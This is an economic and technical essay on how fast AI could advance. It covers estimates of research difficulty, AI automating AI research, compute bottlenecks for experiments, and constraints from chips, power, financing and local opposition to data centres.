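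Demand then determines how long the doublings continue. When computing becomes cheaper, people find new uses for it and buy far more, so chipmakers now sell about a trillion chips a year. Growing sales paid for the rising research budgets that chipmakers needed to maintain the pace. Demand for planes and bridges grows less when they become cheaper. Boeing built 1,574 of its 747s in more than fifty years. Airlines would have bought more if the plane had been cheaper, but passengers have limited time to travel. Similarly, no city needs a million times as many bridges as it had in 1970.

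### AI models, data centres and robots

AI models have most of the advantages that made computing improve quickly. A developer can change one part of training, test it on a small model within days and keep the change if it works, much like the engineers in the model of learning rates. Copying a finished model costs almost nothing, and in the United States nobody needs a permit to train one. The main physical limit is chips, and demand has so far been strong enough to pay for more of them. The largest training runs are a partial exception, because they are so expensive that developers carry out few of them. If a mistake appears only at full scale, developers may have to wait until the next run to fix it, as engineers wait until the next plant to fix a flaw in a reactor design.

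Data centres combine both kinds of production. The servers are standard factory goods and account for most of the cost. The building is a large shed with extensive wiring and cooling, far simpler than a reactor and easier to repeat. But it still needs land, a grid connection and usually the consent of a local government, so the delays common to other American infrastructure can hold up servers that are ready to install. Developers lose a lot of money when expensive chips sit idle, so they have a stronger reason than most transit agencies to pay for speed or build somewhere else.

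Robots are made in factories, so they could become much cheaper. Increasing the total number built from 10,000 to 10 million takes about ten doublings, and if each doubling cuts costs by 20 percent, costs fall by almost 90 percent. Physics limits how much the hardware can improve, because good electric motors already waste little energy and lifting a box still takes the same amount of work. But robots, like solar panels, can become cheap without performing much better. A more serious difficulty is that a robot's parts affect one another. A bigger battery adds weight, which requires stronger motors, which drain the battery faster.

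Workplaces also differ, so engineers have usually had to adapt each robot installation to its site. If AI let the same robot adapt itself to any warehouse or kitchen, manufacturers could sell one standard product in large enough numbers to bring costs down. A factory owner can install a robot with few permits, but a robot that drives on public roads or treats patients has to satisfy the same regulators as a car or a medical device.

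## Whether AI research is getting harder like other research

If Thiel's "nature" explanation is right and scientists run out of easy discoveries, AI research should be getting harder too. The best-known evidence that research gets harder is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which reports that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Yet chip density kept doubling, so research can get much harder without progress slowing.

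### Research effort and research productivity

The economists start from an identity:

growth rate of a technology = research productivity × research effort.

Research effort is research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire. If a firm spends $500 million and skilled workers earn $100,000, its research effort is 5,000 researchers, even if half the money goes to equipment. Research productivity is the yearly growth rate divided by research effort. If 1,000 researchers once raised wheat yields by 2 percent a year and it now takes 4,000 to do the same, research productivity has fallen by three quarters.

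Dividing by wages instead of prices tests the assumption, made in many models of economic growth, that a constant number of researchers can keep a technology growing at a constant percentage rate forever because their equipment improves along with everything else. If that is true, research productivity should stay level.

### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

For chips, the economists assumed steady progress of one doubling every two years, which is 35 percent a year with continuous compounding, or the 41 percent given earlier with annual compounding. An earlier draft with the same title, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), describes how they added up research spending by 30 chipmakers and 11 makers of chipmaking equipment. Effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year. Depending on how many of the companies' projects are counted, productivity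 fell between 8-fold and 26-fold. The blog Nintil repeated the calculation with only the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the equipment companies, in case Intel, by far the biggest spender, had simply become inefficient. Those companies' effort still rose about eightfold in just the twenty years to 2015.

Crops are easier to compare over time, because an ear of corn is much the same as it was in 1960. American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. From 1969 to 2009, research effort on breeding better corn rose 23-fold, or about fivefold if research on pests and weeds is included, yet yields grew no faster. Cotton is an exception, since its research productivity rose slightly on the wider count. Some crop research has aims other than yield, such as surviving drought, and these figures count its effort but not its results. But for that to explain the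 whole decline in research productivity for corn, the share of research aimed at yield would have had to fall by 83 to 95 percent. That estimate comes from What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, which reviews this literature and finds so large a shift hard to believe.

Drug companies' research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014, while the number of new drugs approved per researcher fell by a factor of five. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also compares years of life saved with the number of published clinical trials. For cancer, each trial corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 Americans in 1985, but just over one in 2006. The figure had risen in the decade before 1985, however, so research in a field can become easier for a while.

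The evidence from individual firms covers more of the economy but is cruder, because it measures innovation by sales growth and leaves out decades in which a firm's sales shrank. Among 469 listed American firms that the economists could follow for three decades, sales growth per researcher fell by about 11 percent a year, though it rose at about 12 percent of the firms. A later study of German and Chinese firms, also described in What's New Under the Sun, found a similar decline in Germany and a much steeper one in China.

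Across the American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity, measured by growth in TFP, has fallen 41-fold. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity fell eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s, which leaves a fivefold fall between the 1930s and the 1960s. Both are declines of a little over 5 percent a year, so ideas were already becoming harder to find at about the same rate when Americans were building motorways and jet airliners. If physical technology slowed after 1970 because ideas became harder to find, this must have happened unusually fast in the physical industries, or the growth of research effort there must have slowed.

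### Why chips kept improving anyway

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, although chips are the technology that improved most. The two facts fit together once one asks how much harder research gets for a given amount of progress, instead of for each year that passes. Bloom and colleagues suppose that

research productivity = α × A^(−β),

where A is the level of the technology, α is a constant and β, the difficulty parameter, sets how steeply research productivity falls as the technology advances. To estimate β, they divide the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of the technology. For chips this is 6.8 ÷ 35, or about 0.2. For the economy it is roughly 5 ÷ 1.5, or a little over 3.

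Each doubling of a technology lowers research productivity by 13 percent if β is 0.2 and by 87.5 percent if β is 3. The economists measured an 18-fold decline in chip research productivity between 1971 and 2014. The decline was that large mainly because chip density doubled about 21 times in that period, and 21 falls of 13 percent compound to an 18-fold one.

The 2017 draft gives the following estimates. For crops, the table uses the wider count of research.

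| Technology | Yearly change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | −6.8 percent | 0.2 |
| Sales of listed firms, over three decades | −11.1 percent | 1.1 |
| Cotton yields | +1.3 percent | −0.9 |
| Wheat yields | −3.3 percent | 3.7 |
| Soybean yields | −4.4 percent | 3.8 |
| Corn yields | −6.2 percent | 4.5 |
| US economy (TFP) | −5.3 percent | 3.4 |

The published paper lowers the estimate of β for the economy to 3.1. The *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) lowers it further, to 2.5 or 2.6, by measuring wages in other ways, while the estimate for chips stays at 0.2. The appendix also estimates β from the chip industry's own TFP, which is easier to compare with the economy's productivity than a count of transistors is, and gets 0.3. Chips therefore do seem to be an unusually good subject for research.

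A simple rule for long-run growth follows. Writing S for research effort, the growth rate is

g = α × A^(−β) × S.

When A grows at rate g, the term A^(−β) shrinks at rate β × g. Growth can therefore stay constant only if S grows at β × g to make up for it. Rearranged, this is

growth of the technology = growth of research effort ÷ β.

Suppose research effort grows by 7 percent a year, doubling every ten years. If β is 0.2, the technology improves by 35 percent a year, as chips did under Moore's law, but if β is 3, it improves by only 2.3 percent a year, which is roughly the rate of ordinary economic growth.

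If funding stops growing and effort stays fixed, the rule implies that growth will fall by half in about 14 years from either of those two growth rates. By then, the technology with the low β will be 32 times better and the other only 26 percent better. Knowing that a field is getting harder is of little use to a forecaster without an estimate of β and of how fast effort will grow. Bloom and colleagues suggest that the speed of aeroplanes may be a case of high β, though they don't estimate it.

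### Two objections

Brad DeLong, an economist at Berkeley, thinks the paper measures progress against the wrong standard. *Must-Read* (DeLong, 2017) points out that 25 doublings since the early 1970s had made chips about 32 million times as dense. The next doubling would add another 32 million times the original density, and an early version of the paper found that it needed 25 times as many researchers as the first. DeLong sees no reason to be surprised by this, since each researcher achieves far more than before when progress is counted in transistors instead of percentages.

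What's New Under the Sun answers that growth models derive steady percentage growth from more basic assumptions. They assume that a given quantity of real research resources yields a given number of improvements, and that these resources get better as the economy does. Chip designers now have computers that nobody had in 1971, yet percentage gains per designer fell. What's New Under the Sun also says that people have come to expect percentage gains, which take ever more effort to sustain. Nintil largely sides with DeLong and reads the evidence as showing that the models are wrong and science has always been like this. The disagreement is mostly about what "harder" means. A forecaster needs to know how much effort the next doubling will take, and the estimate from the measured β is the same whichever baseline seems natural.

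The second objection is to the evidence itself. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) argue that Bloom and colleagues observed only growth and assumed that ideas had moved in step with it. Fort and colleagues used American census records on private firms from 1977 to 2021 to compare research spending with patents and, separately, patents with growth.

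The study found that patents per dollar of research, after inflation, rose between 1977 and 2017. The same was true of patents that other firms often cited and of "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. A firm that raised its research spending by 10 percent got about 2.6 percent more patents at the start of the period and 4.8 percent more at the end. The link between a firm's patents and its later growth in sales per worker did not weaken. The part of growth that patents do not predict declined, especially after 2002. This decline could reflect regulation, weaker competition or fewer benefits from other firms' ideas, but the study does not identify which.

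Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents are a poor measure of some ideas because firms keep many inventions secret. The steady link with sales makes it less likely that the new patents are worthless. But the two papers disagree partly because they count different things. Bloom and colleagues define an "idea" as something that improves a technology by a fixed percentage. If a lab produced as many patentable inventions per dollar as ever, but each improved the technology by a slightly smaller percentage, both papers would be right. Fort and colleagues also object, with some justification, that if β can differ for every industry and period, one can always choose values that fit the data.

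In their figures, manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 percent to 12 percent over the period, while firms in information, management and professional services came to hold about two thirds. If research became no less fruitful overall but moved away from physical production, that shift would partly explain the slowdown in physical technology. And if the main difficulty is turning ideas into growth, it delays AI's impact more than its capabilities.

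### When AI does the research

AI research seems to be getting harder, as other research has. Tamay Besiroglu's 2020 master's thesis, which What's New Under the Sun summarises, compared the number of people publishing on computer vision with progress on 56 measures of how well programs interpret images. The number of researchers grew about tenfold but progress did not speed up, so each researcher was contributing less. He found the same for programs that process language. That means β is above zero, but whether it is below one matters more.

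The reason is that AI could supply its own research effort. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and let A stand for the efficiency of their software. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so S is proportional to A. The growth equation becomes

g = constant × A^(−β) × A = constant × A^(1−β).

If β is below one, growth speeds up as A rises, because each doubling of A adds more researchers than the extra difficulty requires. If β is above one, growth slows. Researchers usually report the inverse, 1/β, as the "returns" to research, and ask whether it is above one. When humans do the research, discoveries don't add researchers in this way, so the question hardly arises in studies of corn research.

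Small differences in β greatly change how fast software improves. Suppose the latest doubling of software efficiency took six months. If β is 0.7, the next doubling takes 4.9 months, the one after that takes 4.0, and all future doublings, including these two, take about 26 months in total. Forethought's very uncertain estimate that software could become 10¹² times as efficient amounts to about 40 doublings, nearly all of which would fit into that time. If β is exactly one, 40 doublings take 20 years. If it is 3, as for the economy, the next doubling takes two years and the one after that takes eight. The fast case surely overstates the speed of the last doublings, since β must rise as software approaches whatever limit there is.

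Estimating β for AI is difficult. The crudest method reverses the long-run rule and divides the technology's growth rate by the growth rate of research effort, which gives 1/β. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If effort had tripled each year, 1/β would be the ratio of the logarithms of six and three, 1.79 ÷ 1.10, or about 1.6. If effort had also grown sixfold, 1/β would be exactly one. Outsiders do not know how fast effort grew, partly because it includes the computing that developers use for experiments. Similar calculations for older kinds of software give about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision, so there are estimates both above and below one.

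Past data may also lead us to overestimate what an automated laboratory would achieve. Bloom and colleagues note that doubling the number of researchers in a single year would probably duplicate more work than doubling it gradually, because people would pursue the same ideas. Human research effort has usually taken about a decade to double, but a population of AI researchers might double its effort in months, and its members might also think more alike.

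### What AI is doing for AI research

AI systems already do a good deal of this research, and several organisations now measure how much. One of them, the AI-testing nonprofit METR, is best known for measuring models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that it completes with 50% success. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon doubled about every four months in METR's original measurements. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

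Time horizons measure what AI can do, so they do not give β. Developers were also hiring people and buying chips over the same period, so time horizons could have doubled steadily even as research got harder, as happened with chips. Time horizons do suggest how soon AI could supply most of the research effort, at least where a program can check the work. Models did worse when METR asked them for judgement. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised. Choosing a research direction is more like these judgement tasks than like fixing a bug.

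*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) describes the same division of labour at OpenAI, where researchers use coding agents, AI systems that write and run code for hours at a time. It reports that these agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person on the research staff worked. In January the typical researcher had used them only modestly. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users, about one in ten, were using more than $7,000. From January to July, the agents' success rates generally rose at several levels of task difficulty, which OpenAI judged by how long a person would take.

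However, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still decided which ideas to pursue. As agents take over the rest, those decisions will increasingly limit progress, like the tenth step in Tyler Cowen's example.

METR has also tried to measure how much faster AI is improving as a result. Its staff worked inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. They found that an index combining many tests of a model's abilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for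 perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. When it included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4, and other reasonable methods of calculation gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

Anthropic's confidentiality rules make the result harder to assess. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July.

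Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, takes METR's assessment as a sign that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI does all the work of improving AI, could be less than a year away. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *The Industrial Explosion*, says he thinks the findings are strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating.

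Davidson divides the loop into three steps. Better models supply more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He now thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate improvement in models led to a large increase in the work they could do. The third also looks a little stronger, since some of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning, a fruitful new method in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed. In the terms used for chips, that would mean a lower β, at least for now. But cancer research also had a good decade, so a few good years after a new method are weak evidence about the long run.

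### Whether experiments will run short of computing

Davidson's second step is the most doubtful, because AI research needs chips as well as researchers. Researchers learn which ideas work by training models. If AI supplied a thousand times as many researchers and the number of chips stayed the same, most of the researchers would be waiting to run their experiments.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between researchers and computing, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Suppose the two count equally and the amount of computing stays fixed. If σ is one, research effort is proportional to the square root of the product of researchers and computing, so ten times as many researchers make research 3.2 times as fast, and a hundred times as many make it ten times as fast. If σ is one half, ten times as many researchers make research only 1.8 times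 as fast, and no number of them could more than double its speed, because computing limits it.

Even the milder case, where σ is one, changes the condition for self-sustaining progress. If chips are fixed, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers but raises effort by only 41 percent, so growth accelerates only if β is below 0.5 (1/β above two). The table shows how long the next doubling of software efficiency would take if the last one took six months.

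| β | 1/β | Effort rises in line with AI researchers | Effort also needs computing, which is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (as for chips) | 5 | 3.4 months | 4.9 months |
| 0.7 (as for computer vision) | 1.4 | 4.9 months | 6.9 months |
| 1.25 (as for Stockfish) | 0.8 | 7.1 months | 10.1 months |
| 3 (as for the US economy) | 0.33 | 24 months | 34 months |

On the estimate for computer vision, the need for computing is enough to turn an acceleration into a slowdown.

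Davidson argues that a twofold speed-up from extra labour has already ruled out the most pessimistic views of this bottleneck. With a σ of one half and equal weights, that speed-up would have required an infinite number of researchers. The argument would be conclusive if the number of chips had stayed the same, but OpenAI writes that its available computing has grown significantly since 2025, and Anthropic's presumably has too. Part of the speed-up attributed to AI researchers may therefore have depended on having more chips. Davidson accepts that computing could still become the bottleneck later.

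Some evidence suggests that chips are already scarce. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted experiments on its most advanced models, then called Astra, over concerns about their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The following week, the computing used for one kind of training on that class of models fell by 59 percent. Experiments on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing, so researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting. OpenAI thinks that coding agents are meaningfully speeding up its research, but that computing also limits progress and may limit it more as other bottlenecks shrink.

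Better algorithms should relieve the shortage to some extent, because they let researchers train a model of a given ability on fewer chips and so run more experiments. That helps only if small experiments are informative. Davidson raises the possibility that many important methods work, or can be shown to work, only in very large training runs. If so, even brilliant AI researchers could not discover them without more chips, and Ho and colleagues' sixfold yearly gain would partly reflect the growth of training runs over the same years. Software progress would then slow whenever growth in the hardware supply slowed.

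## Whether chips, power and buildings slow AI development

Shortages of chips, buildings or electricity could delay AI progress, but so far they have not prevented very fast growth in computing. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But growth was faster in 2023, at about sixfold, and each further increase needs bigger projects, which usually take longer.

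### From the chip factory to the power station

An AI chip begins as a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced dies. Manufacturers then package the die, joining it to stacks of very fast memory. Epoch AI estimates that the die is made about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packaged about 8 weeks before. Existing production lines can therefore fill an order within months, but delays are long when manufacturers need more capacity.

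In 2025 the scarce parts were packaging and memory. The four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90 percent of the world's supply of both, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies. TSMC could in principle make more AI dies by making fewer for phones and laptops, but more packaging and memory required expanding the plants. Packaging capacity rose nearly fivefold, from about 15,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025. Memory has been harder to expand. Its share of spending on AI chip components grew from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025, according to Epoch AI, and the shortage spread to ordinary computers. Alderson, who blogs about AI, shows the price of one common type of computer memory rising from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025.

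The table gives typical lead times, meaning the delay between deciding to build or buy something and having it in use.

| Step | Typical lead time |
|---|---|
| Renting chips in an existing data centre | Almost none |
| Buying tens of thousands of chips | About 6 months |
| Building a large data centre | 1–2 years |
| Building a data centre of a gigawatt or more | 1–3 years |
| Expanding an existing chip factory | About 2 years |
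| Getting a large power transformer | About 2.5 years |
| Building a large power station | 2–3 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |
| Connecting a large data centre to the grid | Up to 7 years in northern Virginia |

Most of these figures come from a 2025 Epoch AI essay. The transformer figure is from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, and the utility Dominion gave the seven-year figure to developers in 2024. A gigawatt can power about a million American homes. Developers can order transformers while builders are still pouring foundations, so the longest wait usually matters more than the sum of the waits.

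### Why bigger projects may slow growth

Epoch's essay argues that growth in computing will slow because larger purchases have longer lead times. A laboratory that needs $30 million of chips can rent them immediately. At $3 billion it needs a new data centre, at $30 billion it needs power stations and expanded chip factories, and at $300 billion it needs new chip factories. The lead time rises from almost nothing to four or five years, or roughly a year for each tenfold increase in spending.

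The rest of the argument is that investors put in money in stages, because nobody knows how much a thousand times more computing would earn. They wait to see how much each stage earns before funding the next, so a stage that takes longer to build also delays the money for the one after it.

Epoch put OpenAI's stock of computing in 2025 at more than $15 billion, growing 2.2-fold a year. Suppose each stage of growth multiplies the stock by 2.2, the first stage takes a year, and each tenfold increase in the stock adds a year to the time a stage takes. Each stage would then take about four months longer than the one before, since a 2.2-fold increase is about a third of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale (log₁₀ 2.2 = 0.34).

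| Stock of computing | Date at steady growth | Date if each tenfold increase adds a year |
|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | Mid-2025 | Mid-2025 |
| $33 billion | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| $73 billion | Mid-2027 | Late 2027 |
| $160 billion | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 |
| $351 billion | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| $773 billion | Mid-2030 | Late 2033 |
| $1 trillion | Late 2030 | Late 2034 |

Growth in the last column slows from 120 percent a year to about 40 percent. The trillion-dollar stock arrives four years late, close to Epoch's estimate of around 2035.

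Most of that delay depends on investors waiting for results. If they kept ordering on the old schedule, longer lead times would only postpone deliveries. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold increases, so if each adds a year to lead times, the last delivery would come 1.8 years late, in 2032. The delay also shrinks if lead times lengthen more slowly. Epoch's essay is inconsistent about this rate, giving a year per tenfold increase as its best guess but later implying eight months. It also describes four months as plausible. At four months, the trillion-dollar stock would arrive in early 2032 even if investors waited.

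Slower growth in computing might not affect AI models straight away. Epoch AI notes that a laboratory can use a larger share of its chips for training for another year or two. Laboratories can also outbid other users for chips. Epoch estimates that OpenAI had computing equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, and that the world total in late 2025 was roughly 15 million. OpenAI could therefore increase its computing several-fold by outbidding others, but all the laboratories together could not grow as much this way.

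### The record so far

The slowdown that Epoch predicted had not clearly appeared by late 2026. Growth in chip sales may have slowed a little further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The leading laboratories have been growing faster than the example assumes. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, spending on computing was rising threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic in November 2026. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPU chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of the year as in the second.

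Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, as Epoch's Jason Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Capacity grew faster because new chips have faster memory. To write an answer, a chip must repeatedly fetch the model and its record of the conversation from memory. Agents benefit especially because their records are very long.

Demand has probably grown even faster than supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, and two rough measures of the text that AI systems process about tenfold. The comparison is uncertain because outsiders do not know how large the models in use are. But there are other signs of shortage. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits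 and outages. Cawley's *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (2026) reports that AI companies are taking up new data-centre space as soon as builders finish it.

The biggest sites have grown at a similar pace. In September 2024 the largest was Colossus 1 in Memphis, where Elon Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX) had installed 100,000 H100s. By June 2025 an Amazon site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had the equivalent of 300,000 H100s, and by May 2026 Meta's Prometheus site had the equivalent of 760,000. Epoch AI counted no working chips at Colossus 2, also in Memphis, in early September 2025. It counted the equivalent of 280,000 H100s there six weeks later and 560,000 by April 2026, and expected the site to pass a million that July.

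Developers have taken the largest sites from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. This figure leaves out much of the time developers spend finding a site and securing power, because Epoch dates the start of construction from satellite images of cleared land or from local permits. Even so, some schedules have become shorter. In its 2025 essay, Epoch expected Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana in late 2029 or 2030, but by June 2026 it was projecting that Hyperion would have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s in January 2028.

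### Who pays

Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networks reached 1.4 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its share before the boom. Fortune reported in October that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of up to $740 billion for the year, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. Not all of this spending is for AI or in the United States, but the total is about what Americans spent on the Interstate network over forty years, adjusted for inflation. Epoch projected in June that capital spending by those four companies and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Further growth would then depend more on borrowing.

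Anthropic shows how a young company can borrow on this scale. It announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the programme. A specially created company arranged to borrow $34.5 billion, buy more than a gigawatt's worth of TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders charged 5.75 percent interest on most of the protected debt and 8.5 percent on the unprotected $4.5 billion, which would be repaid last. Other companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build five data centres, and Google partly guaranteed the rent.

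Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the main limit in the near term, but The Information argues that capital has become the primary bottleneck. It cites Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, and calculates that meeting projected demand by 2030 could take nearly $7 trillion. Epoch's example is convincing for tens of billions of dollars, but is weaker evidence about trillions. It also comes from a period of fast growth, as Anthropic's revenue rose about fivefold in the five months to May 2026, and lenders might be less willing to lend after disappointing results.

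The Anthropic loans also weaken the argument about lead times. Lenders arranged much of the money before revenue jumped, without waiting for one stage to pay off before financing the next. Long leases and guarantees from large suppliers let them commit earlier. If the AI business does badly, the guarantees will spread the losses to Broadcom and Google.

### Whether power is the limit

American electricity generation hardly grew between 2007 and 2021, so utilities and their suppliers had little reason to expand. Demand forecasts now change faster than anyone can build. *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (James, 2026) reports that BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, expects American data centres to need 194 gigawatts by 2035, about a fifth of the country's power. This was 83 percent more than the firm had forecast seven months earlier.

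Before a new power station can connect to the grid, engineers have to study its effect and the utility has to build any lines it needs. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that projects completed in 2023 had typically taken about five years from applying for a connection to operating, compared with less than two in 2008. Data centres wait in separate queues. In Texas, large customers had asked for more than 200 gigawatts by late 2025, while the state's record demand was about 85. Many of the data centres in these requests won't be built, because developers apply in several places and build in one, but utilities still have to study the requests.

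Equipment is scarce too. By the end of 2025 GE Vernova, one of the three main makers of large gas turbines, had orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts, equal to four years' output at the rate it hoped to reach in 2026. Epoch's estimate of two to three years for a large power station therefore looks optimistic for anyone who has not already reserved a turbine. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company could end up storing chips that it had nowhere to plug in. Alderson similarly thinks the delays people blame on nervous investors come mostly from shortages of power, chips, memory and construction workers.

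Yet developers have found several ways around grid constraints. Some buy sites that already have power. Three of the five data-centre projects for Anthropic belong to companies that began as bitcoin miners, which had secured large grid connections for their own computers. Others generate electricity on site with smaller turbines, engines or fuel cells, which are easier to get than large turbines but often cost more to run. The developer Crusoe ordered 29 turbines from Boom Supersonic, which adapted the jet engine design for its planned supersonic airliner to generate electricity. Microsoft has agreed to buy the output of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which the plant's owner is restarting.

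Grids also have spare capacity for most of the year, despite their connection queues, because utilities size them for the few hours when demand peaks. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University calculated in 2025 that American grids could serve 76 gigawatts of new demand without new power stations if the new customers cut their use by an average of 0.25 percent over the year. They did not check whether every local power line could carry the load, so the usable amount is probably smaller. And the United States has built power stations quickly since 1970, adding more than 200 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in the 2000s, most of it by 2005.

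China is the best comparison because it has plenty of power but few advanced chips. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and in 2024 it added over 400 gigawatts of capacity while the United States added about 50. Yet since 2022 about 72 percent of the world's AI computing has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. American export controls and the limits of China's chip factories explain most of the difference. So far, access to chips has mattered more than power, but if China could make or buy enough chips, its power supply would become a large advantage.

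Electricity will become a bigger constraint everywhere if computing keeps growing at its present rate. The record for computing at a single site has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten, which implies that computing per watt improves by about 43 percent a year. If total computing grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency keeps improving at that rate, power use grows about 1.75-fold a year (2.5 ÷ 1.43). In mid-2026, AI used roughly as much power as New York State. If that was 30 gigawatts, AI would use about 490 gigawatts by mid-2031, which is about the average consumption of the entire United States. Developers are unlikely to find that much power in five years, so computing will probably grow more slowly by then unless chip efficiency improves much faster.

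### Local opposition

Residents object to data centres because of noise, water use, pollution from on-site turbines and higher electricity bills. In the grid that serves 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois, the price that power stations receive for being available at peak times rose from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $329 for 2026–27. The grid's official market monitor attributed much of the increase to data centres. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, found that it blocked or delayed $98 billion of American projects in the second quarter of 2025.

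Some places have stopped new data centre projects. St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year moratorium in August 2025. Around Dublin, where data centres already used a large share of the electricity, the grid operator stopped accepting most new applications for several years. Compute Forecast's *US Midterms 2026, Part 1* (2026) predicts that the November elections will add to the political risk for American projects.

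A ban in one county has limited effect on total computing, because a data centre can serve customers from hundreds of miles away and the United States has more than 3,000 counties. Developers can build elsewhere, though they lose time and sometimes a good grid connection. Local bans have a greater effect on housing, because a flat in Texas is no use to someone who works in San Francisco. Statewide or national limits on data centres would be much harder to avoid, so they are the form of opposition most likely to delay advances in AI's capabilities.

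### What speed costs

xAI got Colossus 1 running in 122 days, when a project of that size usually takes about two years. It did so mostly by avoiding slow steps. It moved into an empty factory instead of putting up a new building, and brought in gas turbines on trailers instead of waiting for a full grid connection. The turbines began running before the county had issued air permits for them, and residents and civil rights groups objected to the pollution.

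Developers pay for this kind of speed because delay is so expensive. The $34.5 billion for TPU systems, spread over Anthropic's five-year lease, comes to about $19 million a day before interest. A gigawatt of electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour costs about $1.4 million a day. Even if on-site generation doubled the price of power, the extra cost over a year would be less than a month's payments on idle chips.

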